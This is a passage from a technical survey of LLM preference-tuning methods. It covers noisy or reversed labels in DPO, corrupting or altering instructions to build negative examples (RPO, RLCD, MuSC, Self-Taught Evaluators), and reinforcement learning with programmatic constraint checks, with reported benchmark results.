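A pair with reversed labels trains the model to prefer the worse response. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) that a 10% increase in reversed labels can reduce a model's win rate by 30%. Devanathan and colleagues, by contrast, saw almost no change when they reversed half of all labels, probably because DPO had learned little from the correct labels at that setting.

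DPO is vulnerable to mislabelled pairs because it gives the largest weight to pairs that contradict what the model has learned. Suppose the implicit reward of the better response is 2 higher than that of the worse one. If the labels are right, the pair's weight is σ(−2), or 0.12. If they are reversed, the weight is σ(2), or 0.88, about seven times as large. If 10% of otherwise similar pairs have reversed labels, and the model cannot distinguish them from the rest, the opposing updates cancel when the reward margin reaches log 9, or about 2.2. A model that memorises individual pairs can exceed this margin and learn the mistakes as well.

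Several methods adjust these weights. cDPO subtracts ε, the share of reversed labels, from every weight, which stops the model from becoming too certain of any label. rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to every weight. This increases the weight of wrong pairs, but right pairs receive the same addition and outnumber them, so on average the correction restores the direction that clean labels would give.

Xu and colleagues argue that a single error rate is unrealistic, since some pairs are harder to judge than others. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), estimates a separate ε for each pair from the length of the responses, how improbable the model finds them and how far apart their implicit rewards are. If p is the model's own probability that the label is right, the method multiplies the DPO weight by

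(1 − 2ε) × p / ( (1 − 2ε) × p + ε )

With ε at 0.2, the weight of the reversed pair above drops from 0.88 to 0.23, while that of the correct pair drops only from 0.12 to 0.09. At 0.5, the label carries no information and the weight is zero. Above 0.5, the weight becomes negative, and training treats the rejected response as the better one. Because the method relies partly on the model's own judgement to decide which labels to distrust, a model with a mistaken preference could discount the labels that would correct it. To reduce this risk, the team trains the error estimate alongside the model, after a warm-up period in which the model learns general patterns from the data.

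Pairs made by editing avoid judges' mistakes because the editor knows which version is meant to be worse, but the edit can fail. When Rao and colleagues had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model check the rejected responses for invented information, it found some in 47,069 of the corrupted responses and 6,515 of the ordinary ones. The corruption had usually worked, but a weaker editor may leave an answer correct, and training would then push the model away from a good response.

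## Which changes to an instruction make it a negative example

Editing an instruction can also produce a negative example, as long as a good response to the original is a bad response to the edited version. If the response is still acceptable after the edit, training penalizes an acceptable response, as it does when corrupting a response fails to make it bad. The amount of text changed is a poor guide to whether an edit will work, because one new word can reverse what the instruction asks for, while a complete rewording may leave the request the same.

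### A test for corrupted instructions

An altered instruction is corrupted if a response that satisfies the original violates at least one requirement of the altered version. Whether a change corrupts an instruction can depend on the response. Adding "set during a storm" to the lighthouse instruction corrupts it only for stories without a storm, while changing "first-person" to "third-person" corrupts it for every first-person story.

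Suppose that x1 also limits the story to 200 words, and that y1, at about 75 words, satisfies both constraints. Five kinds of change have these effects:

| Change | Altered instruction | Does y1 satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that keeps the meaning | "Write a frist-person story about lighthouse keeper in under 200 words" | Yes |
| Dropped constraint | "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper in under 200 words" | Yes |
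| Contradicted constraint | "Write a third-person story about a lighthouse keeper in under 200 words" | No |
| Unrelated instruction | "Explain how to remove rust from a bicycle chain" | No |
| Edit to fit the response y2 | "Write a third-person story about a lighthouse keeper in under 200 words" | No, but y2 does |

The same edit can contradict a constraint and make the instruction fit y2. For example, changing "first-person" to "third-person" makes the instruction wrong for y1 but right for y2.

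### Noise that keeps the meaning

A model should treat a misspelt instruction like a correctly spelt one. Using the misspelt version as a negative example would train it to do worse whenever a user makes a typing error.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, did the opposite and trained models to give the original response to a damaged instruction. They combined three public datasets into 122,806 examples and damaged 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions. They either deleted stop words (such as "the" and "of") or misspelt, shuffled, deleted, replaced or inserted about 25% of the words.

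The team fine-tuned four models on each version. They tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BBH, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. These are the scores when all the test instructions were noisy too:

| Model | MMLU, clean training | MMLU, noisy training | BBH, clean training | BBH, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.9 | 69.2 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
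| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 61.2 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80.5 | 80.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Noisy training never did worse than clean training here, but most of the gains were under one point. The largest gain was for Qwen 2.5 7B on BBH, but the model still scored below the 54.9 it had before fine-tuning.

Some of these changes damage an instruction's meaning, while others only add noise. One BBH task, which asks which of two phrases has its adjectives in the correct order, illustrates the difference. Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly when the question contained misspellings or lacked stop words, but incorrectly when "following" replaced "correct" and when the words "sentence" and "order" were missing. These four answers prove little, since guessing would get half of such questions right.

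An instruction without a clear meaning is not a corrupted instruction either, because it makes no definite demand that a response could violate. A model trained on such instructions may still learn the task. When Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every training instruction, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3 on BBH with clean test instructions, compared with 60.9 after normal training. They suggest that the model can often infer the task from the accompanying input, such as a paragraph to shorten.

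Paraphrases should likewise count as the same instruction. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, trained a model to treat them that way. Their method, CoIN, compares the vectors with which the model represents whole examples, each made up of an instruction, an input and an answer. It pulls together two examples that differ only in the wording of the instruction and pushes apart examples with different meanings. Alongside the SFT loss, it uses

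contrastive loss = −log( e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ) ) )

where s⁺ is the similarity between the example and its paraphrased version, s⁻ is its similarity to a negative example, and the sum runs over all the negatives. The constant τ, set to 0.05, magnifies small differences in similarity.

The team trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples and compared CoIN with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On ten language-understanding datasets with unfamiliar instructions, CoIN raised average accuracy by 4.4 points when the test instructions contained replaced words and by 1.5 points when they were paraphrased.

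### Unrelated instructions

An unrelated instruction passes the test, but the model learns little from it. For example, training on y1 with the bicycle instruction as the negative example could teach a model that a story is not repair advice, but would teach it nothing about the difference between first and third person.

When Yan and colleagues took their negative examples from different tasks, the contrastive loss fell quickly, but the model became only slightly more robust. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9. A single close negative with a similarity of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.127. A negative from another task with a similarity of 0.3 gives a loss of about 0.000006, which leaves almost nothing to reduce. The team therefore used negatives with the same instruction but a different input and answer. Their result supports using close negatives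 in general, but they did not test edited instructions.

*Instructive Decoding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of altered instruction, using them during text generation with no further training. At each step, the model scores every next token twice, once with the original instruction and once with the altered one. The method subtracts a fraction of the second score, usually 0.3, from the first and picks the token with the highest result.

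The altered instruction was a shortened and shuffled version of the original, a random word, nothing, or a general command to do the opposite of what the user asks. On 119 unfamiliar tasks, the command to do the opposite worked best for all four main models. It improved their scores, which measure overlap with a reference answer, by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Leaving out the instruction improved them by 0.7 to 1.3 points, and on a second dataset it did better than the command to do the opposite.

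Kim and colleagues also found that the altered instructions that did the most harm on their own helped the most in the subtraction. This need not conflict with the case for close negatives, because subtraction can exploit a large existing difference, while training has to create a difference and gains little from one that is already large. The order to do the opposite was the same for every task, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of contradicting a specific constraint.

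### Dropped and contradicted constraints

Leaving out an instruction can help during generation, but dropping a constraint does not produce a corrupted instruction, because a response that satisfies a list of constraints also satisfies the list with any one of them removed. Adding a constraint can produce a corrupted instruction if the response violates the new constraint.

A well-trained model would still give y1 a higher probability under the full instruction than under the version without "first-person", because the full instruction rules out the alternatives. Suppose that a share q of the stories it would write for the shorter instruction are in the first person. If the extra constraint removes the other stories and leaves the relative probabilities of the first-person ones unchanged, then

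P(y1 | full instruction) = P(y1 | shorter instruction) / q

If q is 0.5, the log-probability of y1 should be 0.69 higher under the full instruction, and if q is 0.1, it should be 2.3 higher. Widening the gap further trains the model to avoid first-person stories when the user has left the choice open. There is no such limit when the constraint is contradicted, because an ideal model would never write a first-person story in response to x2.

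Deletion can still help to produce a worse response. A model given the shorter instruction may write a third-person story, which can serve as the rejected response to the full instruction. MuSC, a training method for instructions with several constraints, drops constraints for this purpose. But the shorter instruction does not guarantee a worse response. With q at 0.5, half of the stories would be in the first person anyway.

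### Edits that make the instruction fit the response

A developer can also edit an instruction to make a flawed response correct. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, used such edits to improve preference pairs. When an instruction has many constraints, developers often choose the response that satisfies more of them. That response may still violate constraints that the rejected one satisfies, and training on the pair then rewards those violations.

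For example, suppose an instruction has six constraints, A to F. The chosen response satisfies A, B, C and D, and the rejected one satisfies D, E and F. Reverse preference optimisation (RPO) replaces E and F with their opposites, such as by changing "fewer than 200 words" to "at least 200 words". This repairs the instruction for the chosen response, which now satisfies all six constraints, but corrupts it for the rejected one, which now satisfies only D. The chosen response's lead therefore grows from one constraint to five.

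RPO remains a response contrast, because it compares two responses under the same edited instruction. Its loss is the DPO loss with a target margin:

RPO loss = −log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) − γ × g )

Here x is the edited instruction, r̂ is the implicit reward, and g is the number of constraints on which the responses differ. The team set γ to 0.05, so the target is 0.25 when g is 5.

The team tested RPO on two sets of conversations in which the model has to follow several constraints over multiple turns. The table gives average scores:

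| Model | SysBench, DPO | SysBench, RPO | Multi-IF, DPO | Multi-IF, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.53 | 67.12 | 66.66 | 69.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.64 | 77.83 | 75.92 | 78.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.49 | 63.06 | 63.11 | 66.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.84 | 76.97 | 76.10 | 78.35 |

RPO had about four times as many training pairs as DPO, because almost any two responses could form a pair in either order. It still did better when both methods had 5,000 pairs, with Llama 3.1 8B satisfying every constraint in 70.9% of SysBench instructions after RPO and 66.7% after DPO. The model's SysBench average was 65.47 with γ set to zero, which removes the target margin, so most of the improvement over DPO did not depend on the margin.

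A language model wrote the reversed constraints. The team checked 500 of them by hand and rated 85.2% as perfect, 4.0% as slightly wrong but acceptable and 8.4% as unacceptable. The remaining 2.4% came from constraints that have no opposite.

A corrupted instruction only has to exclude the responses that satisfied the original constraint. Changing "must end with an exclamation mark" to "must end with a period" does this, because every reply that ends with an exclamation mark violates the new version. In one case the model made this same edit as a repair, which was unacceptable. A repair has to allow every response that failed the original constraint, and a reply that ends with a question mark violates both versions.

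Huang and colleagues also warn against changing a ban on mentioning Van Gogh into permission to mention him. No response can violate a permission, so the change has the same effect as dropping the constraint.

### Rewriting unclear instructions

Some instructions are too vague or incomplete to produce useful preference pairs, however carefully a developer selects the responses. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) improved such instructions before building the pairs. The model being trained writes two responses to each instruction, and a reward model scores them. If the lower score is below a threshold, GPT-4o assesses the instruction for qualities such as clarity, completeness and safety, then rewrites it. The model writes two new responses, and the process repeats up to three times.

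The team first compared high-quality and low-quality instructions by sampling several responses to each. Both the best and the worst responses were better when the instructions were clearer. Better worst responses are useful because DPO soon gives little weight to pairs in which one response is very poor.

They then applied the method to 32,000 instructions from UltraFeedback. Using the rewritten instructions instead of the originals in DPO raised Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 11.90% to 18.78%, and Mistral 7B's from 12.95% to 14.60%. Simple paraphrasing lowered Llama's win rate to 9.75%, so new wording alone does not explain the gain.

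Part of Llama's gain may come from using the same reward model to select the instructions for rewriting and to label the pairs. When a different reward model labelled the pairs, the win rate rose only from 11.71% to 13.86%. The detailed assessment also accounts for only part of the effect. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o rewrote every instruction once, and the win rate was 16.23% without the assessment and 19.54% with it.

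Rewriting can also change the task. Human reviewers judged that 88.4% of the rewritten instructions kept the core of the original request. Even when the task stays the same, a more specific instruction may add constraints that the old response violates. Lee and colleagues avoid this mismatch by generating new responses after each revision. A developer who kept the old responses could turn a good instruction-response pair into a bad one. Clear originals are also easier to corrupt, because an editor needs a definite demand to contradict.

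### Hard cases

A response can satisfy a changed constraint by accident. For example, the 75-word story still satisfies the constraint when "under 200 words" becomes "under 100 words". The prompt that Huang and colleagues used to reverse constraints contains a similar mistake. It gives "at most three" instead of "at most two" as the opposite of "at least three", so a response with exactly three items satisfies both the original constraint and its supposed opposite.

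An editor can avoid such accidents by replacing a constraint with one that contradicts it. For *Suri*, a dataset of long texts, Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo make minimal edits to the constraints, and one of the three researchers compared 50 edited versions with the originals. Comparing the two versions is enough if no text can satisfy both. If they merely differ, someone also has to read the response.

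Vague demands about style are harder to contradict. Changing "professional" to "casual" may not work, because a plain, neutral reply could pass for either. Some demands have no obvious opposite, such as one of Huang and colleagues' examples, which specifies an audience of high-school girls. A judge can decide whether the response fits the altered version, but this brings back the disagreements and mistakes that editing was supposed to avoid. Constraints on length, format or point of view are safer because a reader or a program can check them.

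A response may also only partly satisfy the original instruction. When Pham and colleagues had people check 30 texts against their original instructions, the texts fully satisfied about 87% of the constraints and partly satisfied the rest. A story that switches from first to third person halfway through fits x1 about as well as x2, so neither instruction is clearly the right one.

Changing several constraints at once gives some protection against such errors, because a single misjudged constraint is then less likely to make the altered instruction fit the response as well as the original does. The RPO experiments support this indirectly. Llama 3.1 8B satisfied every constraint in 69.9% of SysBench instructions after training on pairs whose responses differed on at least three constraints, compared with 67.7% after training on pairs that differed on one. The drawback is that the comparison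 no longer isolates the effect of each constraint.

### Surface cues

Both sides of an instruction contrast contain the same response, so the model can only learn from the difference between the instructions. Ideally, it learns which constraint conflicts with the response. But edited instructions may also differ from the originals in length or style. The model could then reduce the loss by making the response less probable whenever the instruction looks edited, without learning about the constraint.

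In *Suri*, the corrupted instructions average 386 tokens and the originals about 411. Even a difference this small can be a useful clue to which instruction is corrupted if it is consistent. Overlap in wording is another possible clue, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original instructions after reading the texts and may have reused words that the corrupted versions lack. Pham and colleagues list the effects of instruction length and of overlap with the response as open questions. Many reversed constraints differ from the original only by an added "not", which is a separate risk.

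Using edits in both directions removes many of these cues. If the data always changed "first-person" to "third-person", a model could learn that "third-person" marks a wrong instruction. With the two lighthouse stories, x2 can be the corrupted instruction for y1, and x1 the corrupted instruction for y2. Each instruction then appears once as the original and once as the corrupted version, so its wording alone doesn't reveal which it is. Developers can check for remaining cues by training a classifier to distinguish original from corrupted instructions without access to the responses. If the classifier does better than chance on new examples, the preference-tuned model could use the same cues.

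## Rejected responses written to a corrupted instruction

The simplest way to use a corrupted instruction is to have a model answer it. That answer becomes the rejected response to the original instruction, and the model's answer to the original becomes the chosen response. The result is an ordinary preference pair, so developers can use it for DPO, ORPO or a reward model without changing the loss. Nobody has to compare the two responses, because the label depends only on which instruction the model answered.

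In the lighthouse example, the model writes y1 in response to x1. The developer changes "first-person" to "third-person" to get x2, and the model writes y2 in response to that. The training example consists of x1, with y1 as the chosen response and y2 as the rejected one. x2 does not appear in the loss. DPO compares the two entries in the upper row of the table, −100 and −110.

Altering an instruction makes it easy to get responses with a particular fault. If the model mistakenly uses the third person in 5% of its responses to x1, a developer would need to sample 20 on average to find one such mistake, and would also need a judge to recognise it. With the altered instruction x2, almost every response has the fault, and the story is otherwise as good as the model can make it. However, the model may already be very unlikely to write y2 in response to x1, in which case it learns little from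 the pair. The method also requires a second response, unlike Instructional ORPO, which uses the altered instruction itself as the negative example.

### Opposed prompts in place of labels

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein et al., 2023) uses altered prompts in place of the AI judge in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In RLAIF, a model writes two responses to the same prompt and a language model estimates which is better. The two responses are often so similar that the label is close to a guess. In one example from the paper, both responses helped a user to make a damaging claim about someone. LLaMA-7B gave one of them a 57.7% chance of being better, and its estimates for most pairs were even closer to 50%.

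RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) alters the prompt in two opposite directions. For example, one version asks for a "harmless response" and the other for a "harmful response". The response to the first is the chosen one, and the response to the second is the rejected one. The two prompts should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible, so that the responses differ in little besides harmfulness. RLCD then trains a reward model and runs PPO, as in RLHF.

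The team tested this on three tasks, with about 40,000 prompts for each: replying harmlessly to offensive or unethical messages, giving helpful answers and outlining stories. Either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B produced the pairs, but the model in training was always LLaMA-7B. The two main baselines were RLAIF and context distillation, which is SFT on the responses to the positive prompts alone. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred RLCD's output:

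| Opponent | Source of the pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | LLaMA-7B | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| RLAIF | LLaMA-30B | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| Context distillation | LLaMA-7B | 69.7% | 89.5% | 71.8% |
| Context distillation | LLaMA-30B | 64.5% | 74.9% | 62.2% |

RLCD's large lead over RLAIF disappeared when the larger model produced the data. Human raters also saw the gap narrow, though they never scored RLCD below RLAIF. On helpfulness, where the two scores in each comparison add up to 9, they gave RLCD 5.88 and RLAIF 3.12 with the smaller model's data, but 4.51 and 4.49 with the larger model's.

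Another experiment suggests that the reason is the quality of the judge. Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's pairs of responses but had the model that wrote them decide which response in each pair was better. With LLaMA-7B as the judge, GPT-4 preferred the version trained on the original labels to the one trained on the judge's labels 86.3% of the time on helpfulness and 88.8% on story outlines. With LLaMA-30B, the figures fell to 47.3% and 36.4%. LLaMA-30B is weak by current standards, so a modern judge's labels would probably be more accurate than the original ones for many pairs.

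Context distillation uses the same positive prompts as RLCD but no rejected responses, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the rejected responses add. They seem to have helped most with helpfulness and outlines. On harmlessness, human raters scored the two methods 4.51 and 4.49 when LLaMA-7B produced the data. RLCD also uses reinforcement learning where context distillation uses SFT, which may explain some of RLCD's wins.

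### Judges trained on answers to a different question

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) used altered instructions to train a language model to judge responses. They selected 20,582 reasoning instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The language model Mixtral answered each instruction, wrote a new one that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical", and gave a good answer to the new instruction. That answer became the rejected response to the original instruction.

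The judge, Llama 3 70B, had to explain its reasoning before choosing between the two answers. For each pair, the team sampled 15 judgements and kept one that matched the constructed label, or discarded the pair if none did. They fine-tuned the judge on these judgements, then repeated the process with the improved judge.

They tested the judge on RewardBench, where it has to pick the better of two responses, and compared it with one trained in the same way on HelpSteer2, a dataset with about 10,000 human annotations:

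| Judge | Overall | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B before training | 75.4 | 58.9 | 78.5 |
| Altered instructions, round 1 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 82.6 |
| Altered instructions, round 5 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 81.0 |
| Human labels, round 1 | 85.6 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| Human labels, round 4 | 87.0 | 77.2 | 85.1 |

Training a judge on human labels gave better results after one round, but training on altered instructions gave better results after several rounds. The final difference was small, and the judge trained on human labels remained better at reasoning, even though the altered instructions all came from reasoning tasks.

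The team also tried asking Mixtral directly for a bad answer to the original instruction. After one round, the judge trained on these answers scored 80.7, compared with 83.8 for the judge trained on answers to altered instructions. This may be because models struggle to write convincing bad answers on request. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but were wrong or unhelpful, and it usually wrote ones that were either correct or obviously wrong. When a model answers an altered instruction, its best answer can still be wrong for the original.

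Zeng and colleagues used this approach to build LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs for testing judges. In the largest subset, Neighbor, they matched each instruction with a similar but distinct one from the same dataset. The correct answer was a weak model's response to the original instruction, and the wrong answer was a stronger model's or a person's response to the similar one, so the wrong answer was often better written. In a second subset, GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction. The team kept the pairs that misled most of a set of ChatGPT-based judges, then checked them by hand.

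With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 64.2% of the Neighbor pairs and 76.6% of the GPTInst pairs. These figures rose to 85.4% and 89.7% with the best prompting strategy, which told GPT-4 to put instruction-following first and had it list criteria and write its own answer before judging.

The judge trained by Wang and colleagues improved most on RewardBench's Chat Hard category, from 58.9 to 84.2. That category includes pairs from LLMBar, and some of its pairs resemble the judge's training data, so the overall RewardBench score probably exaggerates how much its judging improved in general. On MT-Bench, its agreement with human judges rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. On unseen HelpSteer2 pairs, its accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

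### Dropped constraints and token weights

In *MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model in training splits an instruction into its constraints, drops 30% of them at random and combines the rest into a shorter instruction. It never drops the first constraint, which usually defines the task. The model then answers both instructions, and its answer to the shorter one becomes the rejected response to the full one. No stronger model is involved, so both responses are text the model could plausibly write.

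MuSC trains on these pairs with a version of DPO that gives each token its own weight:

MuSC loss = −log σ( β × Σ_t r_t × (log ratio of token t in y_w) − β × Σ_t r_t × (log ratio of token t in y_l) )

Each log ratio is log(π_θ/π_ref) for one token, and with every weight r_t at 1 this is the ordinary DPO loss. The weights depend on entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and high when many are plausible. With x_w for the full instruction and x_l for the shorter one,

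r_t in the chosen response = entropy under x_w / entropy under x_l

r_t in the rejected response = entropy under x_l / entropy under x_w

Both weights have an upper limit of 2. Suppose the shorter instruction omits "first-person", and consider the first pronoun in each story. Under the full instruction, the model might give "I" a probability of 95% and "he" 5%, for an entropy of 0.20. Under the shorter one, it might give each 50%, for an entropy of 0.69. In the third-person story, "he" would have a weight of 3.5, which the limit reduces to 2. In the first-person story, "I" would have a weight of 0.29. Training therefore lowers the probability of "he", which breaks the dropped constraint, more strongly than it raises the probability of "I", which the model already gets right.

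Entropy measures only how certain the model is about the next token. In this example, the model is confident because it expects "I", so the low entropy does not mean that "he" fits. The paper explains the weights differently, treating high confidence under the full instruction as a sign that the token fits the instruction.

The team trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on pairs from 2,000 existing instructions, with a small SFT term added to the loss. On CFBench, a test with many kinds of constraint, Llama satisfied every constraint in 30% of instructions, up from 24%, and Qwen did so in 44%, up from 36%. The best competing methods reached 29% for Llama and 41% for Qwen. These methods also trained on the model's own output, for example by having it judge its own responses. Larger models improved too, with Qwen2.5 32B going from 60% to 65%.

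The dropped constraints seem to account for much of the improvement in following instructions. Without the token weights, Llama still scored 30% on CFBench, but its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.96%, about the same as before training. With the weights it was 23.74%. When the model generated its own training instructions, Llama scored 32% on CFBench with the weights and 28% without. Small differences on CFBench are weak evidence, however, because the paper reports both 30% and 34% for what appears to be the same Llama setup.

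### When the label is wrong

All of these methods assume that a response to the altered instruction answers the original instruction worse than the chosen response does. This assumption can fail when the rejected response happens to satisfy the original instruction or when the chosen response is faulty. A model that follows every constraint in only 24% of instructions will often write imperfect chosen responses.

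An invented example shows how much the type of alteration matters. Suppose the model satisfies a constraint 80% of the time when the instruction includes it. If the constraint is missing, the response satisfies it by chance 50% of the time, and if the altered instruction contradicts it, only 5% of the time. Assuming that the two responses are independent, they compare as follows on this constraint:

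| Alteration | Chosen response better | No difference | Rejected response better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint dropped | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Constraint contradicted | 76% | 23% | 1% |

On these figures, contradiction gives far more accurate labels. Yet dropping worked better when Huang, Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of alteration:

| Alteration | Llama 3 8B, CFBench | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2 7B, CFBench | Qwen2 7B, AlpacaEval 2 |
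|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24% | 21.07% | 36% | 15.53% |
| Constraints dropped | 34% | 23.43% | 43% | 19.31% |
| Constraints contradicted | 28% | 18.94% | 37% | 17.82% |
| Constraints replaced with unrelated ones | 28% | 20.48% | 39% | 19.05% |

The team say this is because contradicting an instruction produces responses too far from the chosen ones. Omitting an instruction to write in the first person may also lead the model to make the kinds of mistake it makes when it overlooks that instruction, whereas telling it to use the third person produces a more deliberate violation.

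In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of labels made by omitting a constraint from an instruction. They had a model answer instructions with and without the constraint, and labelled the first answer as satisfying it and the second as violating it. These labels matched human annotations in 97.0% of positions, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 94.0%. If each comparison involved two answers, both figures would mean that the labels gave the wrong order in about 3% of cases. Even when the order is correct, the second answer may still satisfy the constraint, only less well than the first.

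Accuracy also depends on the model that alters the instruction. Zeng and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 for instructions that were similar to the originals but different enough. ChatGPT almost always failed, while GPT-4 succeeded. Even neighbouring instructions from an existing dataset sometimes shared an answer, so the team removed or repaired those pairs by hand. The resulting labels in LLMBar were reliable, with two experts agreeing on 94% of a sample, compared with 63% agreement among the human judges of MT-Bench.

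*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the supposedly better response in RLCD may be the worse one, because models sometimes misunderstand the opposed prompts and because chance affects what they write. Its method uses opposed prompts again to score the finished responses automatically, then trains with DPO.

The filter in *Self-Taught Evaluators* provides weak protection against wrong labels, because it needs only one of 15 judgements to agree with the label. If a pair has the wrong label and each judgement has an independent 20% chance of being mistaken, the pair's chance of passing the filter is 1 − 0.8^15, or about 96%. Requiring a majority to agree would remove most such pairs, but it would also remove correctly labelled pairs that the judge usually gets wrong, and these may be the most useful for training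 it. When a program can check the constraint, developers can avoid this tradeoff by keeping only the pairs in which the chosen response passes and the rejected one fails.

### Learning the constraint or a difference in style

Even a correctly labelled pair can train the model on the wrong difference, because responses to two different instructions may differ in several ways. In RLCD, when the positive prompts mentioned politeness, the model quickly learned to begin most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so Yang and colleagues removed many of these mentions. In another experiment, the prompts asked only for harmlessness, and the model often gave replies unrelated to the conversation. GPT-4 still judged its replies less harmful than RLAIF's 80.3% of the time, so the score did not reveal the problem.

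Training on ordinary preference data can also make a model favour style. Zeng and colleagues found that a reward model trained on human-labelled pairs chose correctly on 70.0% of LLMBar's natural pairs, but only 38.1% of the Neighbor pairs and 30.4% of the GPTInst pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The team had selected difficult pairs, which lowers the scores, but scores this far below chance suggest that the reward model favoured polished text even when it answered the wrong question. Rejected responses to altered instructions should help correct this if they are as well written as the chosen ones. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* and MuSC, the same model writes both.

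Chosen and rejected responses can still differ in unintended ways when the same model writes both. If the corrupted instruction drops a 200-word limit, the rejected stories will tend to be longer, and the model may learn to write short stories whether or not the user wants them. MuSC shows little sign of this, since Llama's average response on AlpacaEval 2 shrank by only about 4%. But that average covers many kinds of constraint, so it would not show whether the model had learned a narrower habit, such as keeping stories short.

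A developer can discourage such habits by using each pair of responses twice. With the lighthouse stories, y1 is chosen and y2 rejected under x1, and y2 is chosen and y1 rejected under x2. Suppose the model learns to favour first-person stories regardless of the instruction, so that the log-probability of y1 rises by 2 under both. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss on the first pair falls from 0.693 to 0.598, but the loss on the second rises to 0.798. The average is 0.698, slightly higher than before training. To reduce both losses, the model has to respond to the difference between the instructions. This method works for constraints that a user might want either way, but not for RLCD's harmlessness prompts, because reversing those pairs would train the model to prefer the harmful response.

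### Reinforcement learning with constraint checks

Developers can also teach constraints without constructing rejected responses. If a program can check whether a response is valid JSON or has fewer than 200 words, reinforcement learning can use the result as a reward.

*MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) contains 9,106 instructions, each with Python code that checks the response. Each instruction constrains one or more of the response's content, format, language and length. A language model added the constraints step by step and discarded instructions with conflicting demands, and people reviewed the results. In tests of 18 models from 2025 and earlier, average accuracy fell from 80.82% on instructions with one type of constraint to 36.76% on those with all four.

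The team then used 7,906 of the instructions to train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several responses to each instruction and training favours those that score above the group's average. The team reports that the models followed instructions significantly better without losing general ability.

Programs cannot check demands such as "write in a warm tone", so Ren and colleagues combined them with a reward model that estimates the probability that a response satisfies a given constraint. The reward model was trained on answers to instructions with one constraint missing, so the approach still depends on altered instructions. The reward is averaged over the constraints, so a response that satisfies four out of five gets about 0.8 instead of the zero it would get from an all-or-nothing reward. Training moves gradually from instructions with one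 constraint to instructions with five.

The team describe the method as free of external supervision because the model writes all the responses and the labels come from the instructions, but GPT-4o wrote the constraints. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) describes the same combination of gradual training and separate constraint scores for reasoning models, but includes no tests on models as large as 32 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 32B, whose IFEval score rose from 82.4 to 85.0.

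Their closest comparison with DPO is with SPAR-8B-DPO, a Llama model of the same size as their own. Their model, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 83.0 on IFEval and 40.0 on CFBench, while SPAR scored 82.4 and 37.0. The two models were trained on different data, and SPAR's rejected responses do not come from altered instructions. A comparison with Self-Rewarding, in which a model judges its own responses, is better controlled because both methods started from Qwen2.5 7B. Reinforcement learning raised that model's IFEval score from 73.9 to 78.9, and Self-Rewarding raised it to 75.2.

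MuSC was not among the methods that Ren and colleagues tested, but the two papers share three benchmarks:

| Method and model | CFBench | FollowBench | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSC, Llama 3 8B | 24 → 30 | 62.4 → 66.9 | 61.5 → 64.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 34 → 40 | 53.8 → 57.5 | 63.6 → 64.5 |
| MuSC, Qwen2 7B | 36 → 44 | 59.8 → 62.7 | 67.2 → 70.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 7B | 47 → 52 | 55.1 → 57.5 | 66.1 → 68.7 |

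MuSC's improvements are at least as large in every column, but this does not show that MuSC is better, because the starting models differ and the test conditions may too. The results suggest that DPO on 2,000 pairs can compete with a more elaborate procedure on these tests. Reinforcement learning may have a greater advantage where programs can check everything, as on IFEval, where Llama 3.1 8B improved by 9.2 points.

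Altered instructions also contributed a good deal to the reinforcement learning results. Ren and colleagues' full method raised the IFEval score of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 61.7 to 71.7. When they removed the program checks and relied only on the reward model, which was trained on answers to incomplete instructions, the score was 67.5, so more than half of the improvement remained.

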